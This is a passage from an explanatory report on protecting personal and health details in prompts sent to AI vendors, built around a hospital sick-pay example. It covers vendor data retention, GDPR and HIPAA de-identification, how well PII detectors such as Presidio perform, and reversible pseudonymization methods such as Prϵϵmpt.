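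OpenAI's duty to preserve new chats ended on 26 September 2025, but it had to keep the chats it had already set aside. In November, Wang ordered it to remove identifying details from a sample of 20 million consumer chats and give the sample to the publishers' lawyers. OpenAI objected that almost all of the chats had nothing to do with the case. The district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld the order on 5 January 2026.

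The strongest evidence in favour of ZDR is that the preservation order did not cover customers who had it, because OpenAI had no stored text of theirs to preserve. The order did cover consumers who had deleted everything. OpenAI broke no promise, since its terms had always allowed for legal obligations, and its *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* still includes that exception.

Removing identifying details before disclosure also protects less than removing them before sending. If the Norhaven prompt were among the 20 million, its protection would depend on whether OpenAI's software recognised "the only children's heart specialist in Norhaven" as identifying, and the hospital would have no say in that. If the officer had deleted the phrase before sending the prompt, neither OpenAI nor the lawyers could have received it.

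### What a promise is worth

Contracts work mainly by making misconduct expensive. A company that violates the GDPR's basic principles can be fined up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A vendor caught training on customers' secrets would also lose business, and the reaction to Anthropic's openly announced rule gives an idea of how much. These threats deter a large, well-known vendor that expects to exist in ten years much more than an anonymous marketplace seller.

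A contract also entitles the customer to be notified. The GDPR requires a processor to report a breach to its customer without undue delay, and the customer then normally has 72 hours to notify the authorities. Without Fireworks' notice, Notion could not have warned anyone. ConductAtlas reads OpenAI's data processing terms as also promising notice when law enforcement demands a customer's data, where the law allows it, which gives the customer a chance to object in court. A large vendor also employs more security specialists than a small-town hospital will, so keeping the data in-house is not automatically safer.

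Norhaven can't verify whether a vendor deletes a prompt or stores it for years. The Dragos experiment exposed ignored zero-data-retention (ZDR) flags, but a customer can't repeat it for each vendor it uses. The threat of a fine deters less when the chance of detection is small, and it comes too late when a vendor breaks its promise by accident.

Compensation also cannot make a diagnosis secret again. A company that loses a contract because its price list leaked can calculate the loss, and a court can order payment. But even if Dr. Keller is compensated, her colleagues will still know that she has cancer. The owner of a stolen password can replace it within minutes of hearing about the theft, so prompt notice helps most with credentials and least with medical facts.

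Bargaining power also affects how much a contract protects a customer. Anthropic redesigned its retention system with the largest American banks. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* describes eight members of a banking group spending months with the company on who holds the data and when a person may look at it. A small hospital accepts the standard terms and can change only what data it sends.

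### Does European law still apply to a stripped prompt?

A customer, such as a hospital, that removes the names from a letter remains responsible under European data-protection law, because it can still tell whom the letter is about.

Article 5 of the GDPR makes data minimization a legal duty. It is therefore hard to justify sending a vendor Dr. Keller's diagnosis or age, which the letter does not need, even with a flawless contract and ZDR. Article 25 requires controllers to build data minimization into their systems and names pseudonymization as one suitable measure. A European hospital therefore has a legal reason to remove unneeded details from prompts, in addition to any contractual one.

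Health data also needs a specific legal ground, such as an obligation under employment law. Deleting the diagnosis from a prompt doesn't take the prompt out of that category. In *Lindqvist* (2003), the EU's Court of Justice treated a web page's mention of a colleague's injured foot and part-time work on medical grounds as data about health. By the same reasoning, "on sick leave" is health data if the text relates to an identifiable person.

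Whether the text still relates to an identifiable person once the vendor holds it is less certain. The leading case is *EDPS v SRB*, which the Court decided on 4 September 2025. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank, Banco Popular. It replaced each author's name with a code and passed the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. Only the SRB could match codes to names. Several authors complained that the SRB had not told them about Deloitte, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, agreed.

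The Court settled three points:

- A personal opinion relates to the person who holds it, so a regulator need not analyse its content and effects to establish the link.
- Pseudonymized data is not automatically personal data for everyone. It may fall outside the definition for a recipient that has no reasonable means of identifying the person, including by comparing the data with other information.
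- The duty to tell people who will receive their data depends on the position of the organisation that collects it. The SRB therefore had to mention Deloitte, whatever Deloitte could or could not work out.

The case arose under the separate regulation for EU institutions, but that regulation defines personal data in the same way as the GDPR.

Deleting only Dr. Keller's name would fail this test. A web search for her job and town is plainly a reasonable means of identifying her, so the vendor would hold personal data. The minimized version, which keeps the sick leave, its start date and the salary, is harder to classify. The vendor knows the employer from the account, but would normally also need the hospital's payroll or absence records to find the name. If it has no lawful or practical way to get them, the prompt may not be personal data for the vendor. That changes if the officer named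 Dr. Keller in an earlier chat that the vendor still has. The classification can thus depend on what else the customer has sent, and one prompt that names a person may make several minimized prompts personal data.

Even with a favourable answer, the data stays personal for the hospital. The hospital still needs a legal ground for using it and must still tell its staff which companies, or kinds of companies, receive their data. It would be reckless to skip the data processing agreement on the theory that every prompt is anonymous, because a prompt is not anonymous if the filter misses a name.

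The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, took a stricter view in draft guidelines on pseudonymization in January 2025, before the judgment. They treat pseudonymized data as personal if somebody could use additional information to attribute it to a person, even when a different party holds that information. The judgment makes this too broad as a general rule, but the guidelines' practical method is still useful. A controller first defines the "pseudonymisation domain", the people and systems that must not be able to link the data to a person, and then checks what information they could combine. For the Norhaven prompt, the domain should include the vendor's staff, its subcontractors and anyone likely to break in. The check has to cover quasi-identifiers such as the job title, as well as the table that turns "Person 1" back into Dr. Keller.

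In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing the GDPR's definition of personal data. Information would not be personal for an organisation that cannot identify the person with the means it is reasonably likely to use, even if somebody else could. In February 2026 the Board and the EDPS urged legislators not to adopt the change, arguing that it went beyond the Court's case law and would narrow the concept of personal data. A hospital can't rely on the Commission's wording unless the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, approve it, and even then the data would still be personal for the hospital.

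### The two American routes

HIPAA's privacy rule doesn't restrict patient information that a hospital has de-identified by one of the rule's two permitted methods, so the hospital can send it to a vendor without a business associate agreement (BAA).

The first route is expert determination. Someone with suitable statistical knowledge must conclude, and document, that the risk of the recipient identifying the person is very small, even using other information reasonably available to that recipient. This suits a hospital that sends thousands of similar letters, because the expert can assess the filter and the type of letter together. It would be far too expensive for one letter.

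Under the second route, Safe Harbor, the hospital must remove 18 types of identifier, including names, account numbers, places smaller than a state (with a limited exception for the start of a postcode), and everything except the year from dates directly related to the person. It must also have no actual knowledge that what remains could identify someone.

HIPAA would not cover the Norhaven prompt even if the town were in the United States, because the law excludes employment records that a hospital holds as an employer, such as a letter about sick pay. If the same details came from Dr. Keller's patient file, Safe Harbor would require removing her name, the town and "3 March". It would allow her salary, her diagnosis and her age, since its list of identifiers includes only ages over 89. The list doesn't mention job titles, but it does include unique identifying characteristics, and a description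 that fits only one person is one of these. The US health department's guidance gives the example of a record that describes someone as the current president of a state university.

The minimized version would fail Safe Harbor because it includes the date, the one detail that may be needed to calculate the pay. The officer could replace the date with a length of time, such as "for nine weeks", and do the rest of the calculation in the payroll system. A placeholder such as "Person 1" is acceptable if the hospital keeps the key to itself and does not derive the code from information about the patient, which rules out initials such as "M.K."

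The same text would therefore need different edits under the two legal systems. Safe Harbor allows the hospital to send "breast cancer" but not "3 March". Under the GDPR's minimization rule, the hospital can send the date if the pay depends on it, but has no reason to send the diagnosis. A filter built only to satisfy Safe Harbor would let the diagnosis through, although that is probably what Dr. Keller would most want to keep private.

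## How does software find sensitive details, and how many does it miss?

HIPAA's Safe Harbor route lists 18 types of identifier to remove, but somebody still has to find them in each letter. A hospital that sends hundreds of prompts a week will want software for that. The software usually works in stages, because a card number, a surname and a diagnosis are recognised in different ways.

Presidio is a widely used free tool that Microsoft developed and a project called Data Privacy Stack now maintains. Its analyzer marks passages that look sensitive and gives each a confidence score, and its anonymizer replaces them.

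### Patterns, names and context

The first stage looks for values with a fixed format. Email addresses have an @ and a domain, so a regular expression, a short pattern that describes a sequence of characters, matches almost all of them. In *GLiNER Guard* (2026), which tests a detection pipeline on Russian text, the email rule scored 100% and the bank-card rule 95.5%.

Long numbers are harder, because an order number can look like a card number. Software can test the digits with a checksum, such as the Luhn rule for payment cards. It doubles every other digit, starting with the second from the right, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds up all the digits. The total must be a multiple of 10. The number 4111 1111 1111 1111 has a total of 30, so it passes. One random number in ten would also pass. Presidio also checks the nearby words, and gives a number a higher confidence score if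 "card" or "payment" appears next to it.

A strict checksum can cause a leak. If the officer mistypes one digit of a real card number, the number fails the checksum, so the software doesn't flag it and the vendor receives 15 correct digits. *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (Hsu and Berlin, 2026) describes a detector from the technology company Cisco that avoids this by flagging anything the text presents as a card number, valid or not.

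The Norhaven prompt contains no email address, phone number or account number, so number patterns would leave it unchanged.

The second stage is a named-entity model, a neural network that has learned to recognise people, places and organisations from texts in which somebody marked them. It judges a word by its surroundings, so it can recognise "Maria Keller" without a list of surnames. Presidio uses a model from the software library spaCy by default. If this stage goes well, the prompt becomes:

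> "Dr. [PERSON], 47, the only children's heart specialist in [LOCATION], has been on sick leave since [DATE] with breast cancer. Her salary is €9,400 a month. Draft the letter about her sick pay."

This version protects Dr. Keller poorly because the model leaves in the job title, which isn't a name, and the vendor knows from its billing records which hospital sent the request. The model also leaves in the diagnosis, though it removes the date.

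The third stage is a small language model on the customer's own machine. It can follow a plain-language instruction such as "mark every phrase about a person's age, job or health". If it works correctly, the age, job and diagnosis are removed, but the salary stays because the instruction didn't cover it. The vendor can also still tell from the word "her" that the employee is a woman.

The last stage replaces each marked passage with a label or with a substitute that the software can later turn back.

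### An early version in the browser

*Casper* (Chong, Yao and colleagues, 2024) builds all these stages into a Chrome extension that checks prompts to ChatGPT. Users can add their own keywords to the pattern rules. A named-entity model with 110 million parameters then searches for names, and Llama 3, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, searches for sensitive topics.

Casper uses Llama for a narrower task than the one described above. Llama classifies a prompt as yes or no on a question such as whether it contains medical information, and Casper warns the user if the result is yes. Casper would replace Dr. Keller's name and warn the officer about a medical topic, but the officer would have to delete "breast cancer" by hand.

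Two adjustments made the small model usable. Casper gives the model only the nouns from the prompt, because language models tend to confuse a question about a text with questions inside the text. Casper also asks the model about one topic at a time. Accuracy was 96.6% for a single topic and 32.4% when the question covered several.

The whole check took under 2.5 seconds for a prompt of about 15 tokens (word pieces) but up to 22.5 seconds for one of 1,000 tokens, so a personnel file would take far longer than the Norhaven request. Llama occupied about 6 GB of memory.

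In tests, Casper's named-entity stage flagged 98.5% of prompts that were supposed to contain a name, address or company, and wrongly flagged 13.3% of the others. Llama recognised 83.2% of prompts on legal topics. GPT-4 Turbo wrote all 4,000 test prompts, mostly single tidy questions, and caused some of the errors. For example, it wrote "the provided address location" instead of an address, which left Casper nothing to find. The percentages count prompts, each built around one detail, so they do not measure how well Casper would find ten details in one letter.

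### Why 95% is less than it sounds

Researchers score detectors with two numbers:

- recall = TP / (TP + FN)
- precision = TP / (TP + FP)

Recall is the share of sensitive details that the software finds, R = TP / (TP + FN), and precision is the share of flagged passages that are sensitive, P = TP / (TP + FP). TP (true positives) is the number of sensitive details found, FN (false negatives) is the number missed, and FP (false positives) is the number of harmless passages flagged. Low recall leaves people's sensitive details exposed, and low precision removes words the model may need. Many papers combine the two measures into F1 = 2PR / (P + R), but F1 counts a leaked diagnosis and a needlessly deleted date as equally bad.

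The software should remove five details from the Norhaven prompt: the name, age, job, town and diagnosis. The second stage found two of them, missed three and also flagged a date the letter may need, so its recall is 40% (2/5) and its precision is 67% (2/3). The same output would score 100% on both measures in a benchmark that counts only names, places and dates.

Recall is also measured per detail, whereas the customer cares about whole prompts. If a detector finds each detail with probability r, and its misses are independent, it finds all n details in a prompt with probability rⁿ. At 95% recall, it would find all the details in a ten-detail prompt about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰), so about four in ten such prompts would leak at least one detail.

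Software misses more sensitive details in longer documents, which tend to contain more of them. Synthetic records in the benchmark from *REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) contain an average of 24 details each. *Redakto* (Saha, Röhr and Bießmann, 2026) reports an average of 86 per document in a set from the European Court of Human Rights.

| Recall per detail | All 10 found | All 24 found | All 86 found |
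|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 29% | 1% |
| 99% | 90% | 79% | 42% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 98% | 92% |

Real misses are not independent, since a detector that misses an unusual surname once will probably miss it again three lines later. When misses cluster like this, more prompts have all their sensitive details removed than the table shows, up to 95% of them at 95% recall. But the same people's details then leak repeatedly, and one missed mention of a name exposes it even if all the others are removed.

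### One tool, many scores

Microsoft tells Presidio's users that every detection method makes errors. Presidio's error rate varies widely between tests. Zafar and Nowaczyk (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, measured its recall, the share of sensitive details it finds, at 89% on tidy English sentences and 78% on messy ones. On messages from maths tutoring, *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026) reports a recall of 75% and a precision of only 25%, because Presidio mistook mathematical notation for identifiers. *PIIBench* (2026), which merges ten datasets, reports a recall of 13%.

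Part of this spread comes from differences in scoring. *PIIBench* counts a detail as found only if the detector marks exactly the right characters and names the right type. That is too strict for redaction, since deleting a phone number protects it even if the detector labels it wrongly. Zafar and Nowaczyk accept any overlap, which is too generous, since a detector that removes only "Maria" from "Maria Keller" gets full credit.

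Albanese, Ronco and D'Ippolito (2026), in *Anonymous-by-Construction*, compared several methods of removing sensitive details from the same collection of more than 10,000 customer-service chats. They then asked GPT-3.5 questions about 50 of the chats, before and after removing the details, and counted how often the answers matched.

| Method | Recall | Same answer, all questions | Same answer, questions that depend on a name or similar detail |
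|---|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 56% | 61% | 52% |
| Google's Data Loss Prevention service | 65% | 52% | 36% |
| Deleting improbable words | 98% | 57% | 26% |
| Replacing improbable words | 98% | 82% | 75% |
| Local model GPT-oss, 20 billion parameters | 99% | 95% | 96% |
| Local model DeepSeek-r1, 7 billion parameters | 99% | 93% | 93% |

The deletion method uses a language model to estimate how predictable each word is and removes the unpredictable ones. Names and account numbers are hard to predict, so the method removes nearly all of them, but it also removes much else that the questions were about. The two local models replace sensitive details in each message with invented ones of the same type. Before comparing answers, the researchers changed the substitutes back to the originals, which is impossible with deleted words.

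Albanese and colleagues told the local models to replace words that are "numbers and nouns", including all dates. A model that replaces almost everything will have high recall, so the 99% is hard to interpret without precision, which they don't report. Their questions were about who was mentioned, whether the customer was dissatisfied and whether the chat was complete, and false numbers do little harm to those answers. In the Norhaven prompt, the same instruction would change the €9,400 salary and the 3 March date, and the vendor's model would then calculate the wrong sick pay. The personal details in the chats were also synthetic, and they covered eight types, such as names, order numbers and postcodes, but no diagnoses or jobs.

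### Detectors trained for the job

A detector does better on the kind of text it was trained on. Redakto, a free tool from Berlin, uses models that Saha and colleagues trained separately for each field. Recall was 92–94% on German emails, averaged over 14 types of detail, and 94–96% on German legal texts. The email result is more convincing than most because the emails contain naturally occurring personal details. In the legal texts, though, only a quarter of the marked items are people, places or organisations, and the rest are things like statutes and court decisions. Results were lower on clinical texts, where the training material was a synthetic collection with just 1,439 marked details.

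OpenAI's Privacy Filter is an open-weight detector that can run on a laptop. It uses the words on both sides of each token to label sensitive text in eight categories: people, addresses, emails, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers and secrets such as passwords. *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (De Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026) reports 98% recall on a large synthetic benchmark.

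Other tests of Privacy Filter have found lower recall. *Locale-Conditioned Few-Shot Prompting Mitigates Demonstration Regurgitation in On-Device PII Substitution* (2026) reports 63% recall on 100 template sentences that come with the model. In *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, Uppala (2026) tested the model on 32 benchmarks and found 82% recall on synthetic medical text and 49% on English financial documents, where it missed details such as employers' names in running prose. On the same medical and legal benchmark, *GLiNER2-PII* (2026) puts Privacy Filter at 64% to 67% and its own open model at 68% to 72%.

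Training on local examples closes much of the gap. When de Bourcy and colleagues trained Privacy Filter on a tenth of that benchmark's training texts, its F1 rose from 0.55 to 0.96. Some of the gain came from learning the benchmark's unusual rule that only details about the author count. To teach the detector its own rules, a hospital would first need someone to mark the details in several hundred of its letters.

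None of Privacy Filter's eight categories covers a diagnosis, a job or a salary. REDACT tests that gap with 51 types of detail in 25 languages. Presidio's recall was 7% for the most sensitive group, which includes health, religion, criminal offences and dates of birth, compared with 74% for the large model GPT-4.1 and 77% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, also a large model. Presidio found 2% of partial mentions, such as initials or the last digits of a number, while the large models found 78% and 84%. All the test text is synthetic, and Vats and colleagues caution that generated text may state a religion or an illness more plainly than people do.

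Large models seem to be the best detectors of sensitive details, but the strongest ones run on vendors' servers. A customer who sends a full letter to a vendor to find out what to hide has already disclosed it. Newer models also make mistakes. On *PrivacyBench V2.5*, a test of detection and replacement designed by the software company Tonic.ai, GPT-6 Astra scored 90.1% and Claude Opus 5 scored 89.9%. Tonic's own product came first with 95.3%.

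The correct answers to these tests are themselves disputed. Hsu and Berlin had a language model relabel a popular synthetic benchmark. The original labels treated the code in "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!" as a passport number, although the sentence doesn't mention a passport. For the same text and the same output, their detector's recall for social security numbers was 24% under the old labels and 92% under the new ones. They set the detectors' thresholds on 100,000 real conversations so that each detector falsely flagged at most one conversation in a thousand. This makes their comparison more realistic than most, but it covers only structured identifiers, and they still measured recall on synthetic text.

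### What slips through

Typing errors hurt the simpler detectors most. Zafar and Nowaczyk built 560 examples with misspellings, missing punctuation, slang and mixed languages. On the misspelled ones, spaCy scored an F1 of 0.52 and Presidio 0.66, while Qwen2.5-3B, a language model small enough to run locally, scored 0.87. Presidio's email pattern missed addresses written as "john at gmail dot com". Qwen's output was unreadable in 14 cases, so client software needs to block a prompt when its detector fails instead of sending it unfiltered.

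Recall for places fell to about 46% for all three systems. A program had invented many of the town names, such as "Kellieborough", and the detectors hardly ever recognised those. Real villages are more likely to appear in a model's training text, so the test may exaggerate the problem. Qwen also did better than its score suggests, because it often marked the town as part of a longer address, and redacting that address would have removed the town anyway. Zafar and Nowaczyk recommend running different kinds of detector together, so that a detail gets through only if all of them miss it. If Presidio and Qwen missed details independently, together they would find about 95% of the details in the messy text. They miss some of the same details, though, so the real figure is probably lower.

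Filters can miss sensitive details in chats when a message lacks context. De Bourcy and colleagues found that Privacy Filter caught 92% of phone numbers when words like "my home number" came first, but 32% when the number stood alone. If a chatbot asks for a phone number and the user types only the digits, a filter that checks each message separately won't see the question that identifies them.

People with unusual names get less protection. According to *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (2025), recall drops by 20% to 40% when a name could be mistaken for something else. De Bourcy and colleagues say Privacy Filter may miss uncommon names, names that follow regional customs, and initials. A filter with good average recall may therefore repeatedly expose the few employees whose names were rare in its training data.

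Detection rates also vary by language. For three types of number, Hsu and Berlin's detector found 100% of the undisputed cases in English and about 65% in Hindi and Telugu. The evidence on Privacy Filter conflicts. OpenAI's own synthetic tests show 89% recall for Russian, while Uppala reports an F1 of 0.03 for names in Ukrainian, which uses nearly the same alphabet. Uppala tested on encyclopedic texts, and Privacy Filter is meant to find private people, so low scores are expected, but English still reached 0.40 on the same kind of text. A hospital with Ukrainian patients would have to test the filter on its own letters.

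Scans need an extra step because a text filter cannot read images. Software must first convert the image into characters, and Microsoft's *Presidio* page lists a separate module for images. The conversion may misread "rn" as "m" or the letter O as a zero. A misread digit breaks a card number's checksum, and a misread letter can make a surname unrecognisable. REDACT imitates such errors but groups them with already masked details. Presidio found 7% of that combined group, which doesn't show how many names it would miss in real scans.

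Trade secrets often match no category. "We will close the maternity ward in June" names nobody and contains no number, but a hospital might badly want to keep it secret. The benchmarks above would not count it as a miss, since they measure personal details and, in some cases, passwords. The hospital could add the project's code name to a keyword list or have a local model look for closure plans, as Casper's users can with topics they choose, but both methods work only for secrets that somebody thought of in advance.

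### A person checks before sending

De Bourcy and colleagues advise keeping human review in medical, legal, financial and personnel work. The officer has information that no detector has, for instance that Norhaven has only one children's heart specialist and that people on the ward are talking about her absence. The officer also knows whether the letter needs the date.

The benefit of human review is easy to estimate but hard to measure. If the software finds 95% of sensitive details and a reviewer catches half of the rest, recall rises to 97.5%, and the chance that a prompt containing ten such details is sent with all of them removed rises from 60% to 78%. To catch missed details, the reviewer has to read the text the software didn't highlight, because checking only the highlighted passages reveals just false alarms.

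The main drawback of manual review is the time it takes. At 240 words a minute, the Norhaven prompt takes about ten seconds to read and a 10,000-word personnel file about 40 minutes, which may be longer than the task would have taken without AI. An agent that sends hundreds of requests an hour leaves no time for review. False alarms add to the work, because at the 25% precision Presidio had on the maths messages, a reviewer would dismiss three flags for each correct one.

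Reviewers also disagree about how sensitive a detail is. Vats and colleagues had two people check 510 details, and they agreed on the level of sensitivity for 90.5% of them. Most details fall into the same few levels, so much of that agreement would occur by chance. After correcting for chance, agreement was only 0.25 on a scale where 1 is perfect. An organisation that relies on review therefore needs written rules about what to remove.

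Casper holds a flagged prompt until the user clicks to acknowledge the warning. But the click takes only a second, and an officer who has dismissed a dozen warnings about harmless prompts, such as questions about the capital of France, may not read the next one.

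## How can details be replaced and put back?

After the officer deletes Dr. Keller's age, job and diagnosis, the letter still needs her name, and perhaps the town for the address line. Pseudonymization keeps both from the vendor and still produces a finished letter. The client's software replaces each original with a substitute, records the pair in a mapping table on the customer's machine, and uses the table to put the originals back into the answer.

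The substitutes have to be consistent so that the model can tell one person or place from another. *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a tool that turns every "London" in a document into location 1 and every "Berlin" into location 2. If both became [LOCATION], the model could not tell which of the two cities a sentence was about.

### Labels, codes and false names

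After the officer's deletions, the prompt begins "Dr. Maria Keller in Norhaven has been on sick leave since 3 March." The software could replace the name and the town in three ways.

| Substitute | What the vendor receives | If restoring fails |
|---|---|---|
| Numbered label | Dr. [PERSON_1] in [PLACE_1] has been on sick leave since 3 March. | The letter is visibly unfinished |
| Random code | Dr. x7Qm2R in k94TzB has been on sick leave since 3 March. | The letter contains gibberish |
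| Surrogate | Dr. Anna Berg in Westerby has been on sick leave since 3 March. | The letter looks finished but names the wrong person |

Replacing details with random codes can make a model's answers less accurate. In *Prϵϵmpt*, Roy Chowdhury, Glukhov and colleagues compared substitutes on 31 questions about facts in short texts, such as a card number or a purchase date. The model answered every question correctly when the substitutes had the same format as the originals, but only 77% with random values of the wrong length and 71% with random strings. Tokenization systems can avoid some of these errors by issuing codes in the original format, such as a false 16-digit number for a card.

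Labels and surrogates are harder to rank. The software can restore a detail only if its substitute appears in the answer. *Veil-Then-Reveal* (Elmahallawy, Shaaban and Carroll, 2026) measured how often three small open-weight models repeated substitutes. They repeated 42%, 49% and 80% of the surrogates, compared with 48%, 43% and 69% of the labels. Most omissions probably had little to do with the substitution, because one of the models left out about as many real values when nothing had been replaced. In a smaller test, telling the model that the identifiers were synthetic and should be copied exactly raised the number it repeated from 31 to 52 out of 137.

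### How restoring goes wrong

Restoring names works best in languages where they rarely change form. In *Reversible Pseudonymisation of Documents Sent to External LLMs*, Beskorovainyi (2026) had two local models write a summary and a reply letter for each of 190 English and 190 Russian synthetic documents. Beskorovainyi's own software restored over 99% of the labels in the English answers. In Russian, where a name's ending depends on its role in the sentence, it restored only 94.6% of the name labels with the weaker model, and about a quarter of the answers contained at least one wrong name. Beskorovainyi checked all 289 failures by hand. In 188, the software had produced a wrong form of the surname, such as the plural "Kharitony" for "Kharitonov". In another 82, it had already stored the name wrongly.

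The models also damaged labels, for example by dropping a bracket. Beskorovainyi's software tolerates such changes and restored all 65 altered labels in the English answers, but a stricter tool restored almost none of the labels that a model had altered. One model also made up labels, writing [ORG_2] in replies to documents that named no such organisation. Software cannot restore these labels because there is no original detail to put back.

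Surrogates are harder to convert back when the model abbreviates them. If the model opens the letter with "Dear Dr. Berg", a search for "Anna Berg" misses the greeting. Replacing "Berg" alone would fix the greeting, but might also turn "Berg Street" into "Keller Street". Translation causes a similar problem for placeholders, since a model writing in French may change [PERSON_1] to [PERSONNE_1].

More serious errors arise when the model reasons from a false detail, because the software restores the original detail but does not correct the model's conclusions. In one of Elmahallawy and colleagues' examples, the software replaced Richmond Bowie Deckow with Samantha Leonard, and the model offered to "contact her", so the restored answer paired the right name with the wrong pronoun. A false town can do more damage, because if Westerby is in another country, the model may apply that country's sick-pay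 rules to Dr. Keller.

Software that replaces each date separately can put events in the wrong order. Elmahallawy and colleagues give the example of an article written in August 2014 and updated in January 2017. After replacement, the update was dated 72 years before the article. They fix this by moving all dates in a document by the same number of days, which preserves the intervals. The software also has to move the current date given in the prompt, or a future appointment may end up in the past. In 97 test documents, the model put two dates in the right order 54% of the time after separate replacement and every time after a common shift.

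A surrogate can also bring in facts about somebody else. A model with web search might find a real Anna Berg and add her details to the letter. The opposite problem arises when the model has no information about the surrogate. A user in Elmahallawy and colleagues' data asked which degree programmes would best prepare them for a career at Boeing. The software replaced the universities and Boeing with invented companies. The restored answer recommended Carnegie Mellon and Columbia, although the model had received neither name and had compared two fictitious firms. A model can draft an officer's letter without any information about Dr. Keller, but useful advice about a university depends on which university it is.

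### Prϵϵmpt: encryption for form, noise for value

Roy Chowdhury and colleagues presented Prϵϵmpt at the security conference NDSS in February 2026. Prϵϵmpt treats details differently depending on what the model needs from them.

Prϵϵmpt assumes that only the format of names, card numbers and phone numbers matters. It replaces them using format-preserving encryption, a cipher whose output has the same format as its input. In effect, a secret key shuffles all possible values. The American social security number 055-46-6168 might become 569-83-4469, and the same key recovers the original. Without the key, the result looks like any other number of its kind. The client stores only the key, however many prompts it sends, so it needs no mapping table for these details.

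Names need an extra step because the cipher works on digits. In a longer version of the paper, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues explain that the software keeps numbered lists of 1,000 first names and 1,000 surnames. If Maria were number 412 and Keller number 087, the cipher would encrypt 412087. If the result were 730955, the surrogate would be first name 730 and surname 955. A name missing from the lists gets the last number, so two unlisted names could receive the same surrogate. This may explain why Prϵϵmpt restored only 72.9% of names in a test by Elmahallawy and colleagues, who designed a rival system.

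This kind of encryption also needs a large set of possible values, and a list of about 195 countries is too small. Prϵϵmpt's code uses a cipher called FF3, which the American standards body NIST left out of its 2025 draft standard. The draft keeps another cipher, FF1, but requires a larger set of values.

For salaries, ages and other numbers that the model calculates with, an unrelated false value would make the answer useless. Prϵϵmpt instead changes the number slightly at random, under a rule called metric differential privacy:

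Pr[M(x) = y] ≤ e^(ε·d(x, x′)) · Pr[M(x′) = y]

- x is the true value, and x′ is any other value it might have been.
- M is the random procedure that alters the value.
- y is the altered value that the vendor receives.
- Pr[M(x) = y] is the probability that the procedure produces y when the true value is x.
- d(x, x′) is the distance between the two values, here the difference in euros.
- ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection. A smaller ε means more noise and more privacy.
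- e is the mathematical constant 2.718…

The rule limits how strongly the altered value can point to one true value over another. If two salaries are close together, each could easily have produced the number the vendor sees. Ordinary differential privacy would apply the same limit to every pair of salaries, however far apart, which would take so much noise that the number would be useless.

Adding Laplace noise is a simple way to meet the rule. The noise is as likely to raise a number as to lower it, and large changes are exponentially rarer than small ones. Its scale, which is also the average size of the change, is 1/ε. At ε = 0.01 per euro, the scale is €100, and about one change in 20 exceeds €300.

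Suppose the noise turns Dr. Keller's €9,400 salary into €9,350, which is €50 from the true salary and €250 from a salary of €9,600. The likelihood of seeing €9,350 is proportional to e^(−0.5) if the salary is €9,400 and e^(−2.5) if it is €9,600, so the true salary is e², or about 7.4, times as likely to produce it. This is the largest ratio the rule allows for salaries €200 apart, since 0.01 × 200 = 2. (For continuous noise, the rule applies to probability densities.) A vendor that had considered both salaries equally likely would now put the chance of €9,400 at 88%.

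The protection weakens as values get further apart. For a salary of €4,000, the limit is e^54, which is no limit in practice. The vendor can therefore tell that the letter concerns a well-paid employee, but not the exact salary. Prϵϵmpt itself picks from a fixed list of whole numbers instead of using Laplace noise. The true value is the most likely choice, and the most distant values are the least likely.

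The client cannot remove the noise from the answer. If sick pay were 80% of salary, the model would write €7,480 instead of €7,520. A mapping table wouldn't help, because it would contain only the salary, not the €7,480 the model calculated from it. Noise is therefore suitable when an approximate figure will do, such as in a request for a savings plan, but not for a letter that must state an exact amount.

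### What Prϵϵmpt achieved in tests

Roy Chowdhury and colleagues tested four kinds of task. The figures below are for GPT-4o, except the row on short texts, which is for GPT-4.

| Task | Result without protection | Result with Prϵϵmpt |
|---|---|---|
| Translating sentences with names into German | 0.287 | 0.278 |
| Translating sentences with names into French | 0.432 | 0.419 |
| Questions about short texts on finances and customer orders | Not reported | 100% correct |
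| Questions about book and film summaries | 1 (the reference) | 0.934 similarity |
| Calculations from company accounts, median error | 0% | 40% at ε = 0.1; 4% at ε = 1; 2% at ε = 2 |

The translation scores are BLEU scores, which measure overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 1. The similarity score measures how similar the protected answer is to the unprotected one, and an unrelated answer scores about 0.15.

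Translation is close to an ideal case for encryption because a sentence usually translates the same way whoever it is about. But changing a girl's age from 9 to 11 made one translation program switch from the masculine German word for "player" to the feminine one. The sets were also small, with 50 sentences per language and about 50 questions on the short texts.

The company accounts are the hardest test because the model had to calculate with noisy numbers. An error of 4% might be acceptable in a rough forecast but not in payroll. The ε values refer to the paper's own units of distance, so a hospital can't compare them directly with 0.01 per euro.

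### What the guarantee leaves out

Prϵϵmpt's guarantee covers only the individual values that the software has found, not the text around them. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues give the example "My neighbor is in an abusive marriage", which is sensitive although no single word in it is. In the original Norhaven prompt, neither the cipher nor the noise would change "the only children's heart specialist" or "breast cancer". Prϵϵmpt also has no method for places, organisations or email addresses. Elmahallawy and colleagues found that it left 52% of 664 real user requests unchanged, and nearly all of those still contained personal details.

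Sending the salary repeatedly with fresh noise weakens the protection, because the vendor can average the results. The values of ε add up, so if the officer sends it four times, the limit for salaries €200 apart rises from e² (about 7) to e⁸ (about 3,000). Prϵϵmpt sets its privacy budget, the total ε it allows, separately for each session and keeps no record of earlier sessions, so the officer could exceed it over a week. The client could send the same noisy salary every time, but then it would have to store that value.

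Related numbers in one prompt cause the same problem. For example, a monthly and a yearly salary reveal the same fact twice. By default, Prϵϵmpt divides its privacy budget among all the numbers, which makes each one noisier. If the user points out the connection, Prϵϵmpt can add noise to the monthly salary once and multiply the result by 12. This reveals nothing more about the salary and keeps the two figures consistent.

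### SurrogateShield

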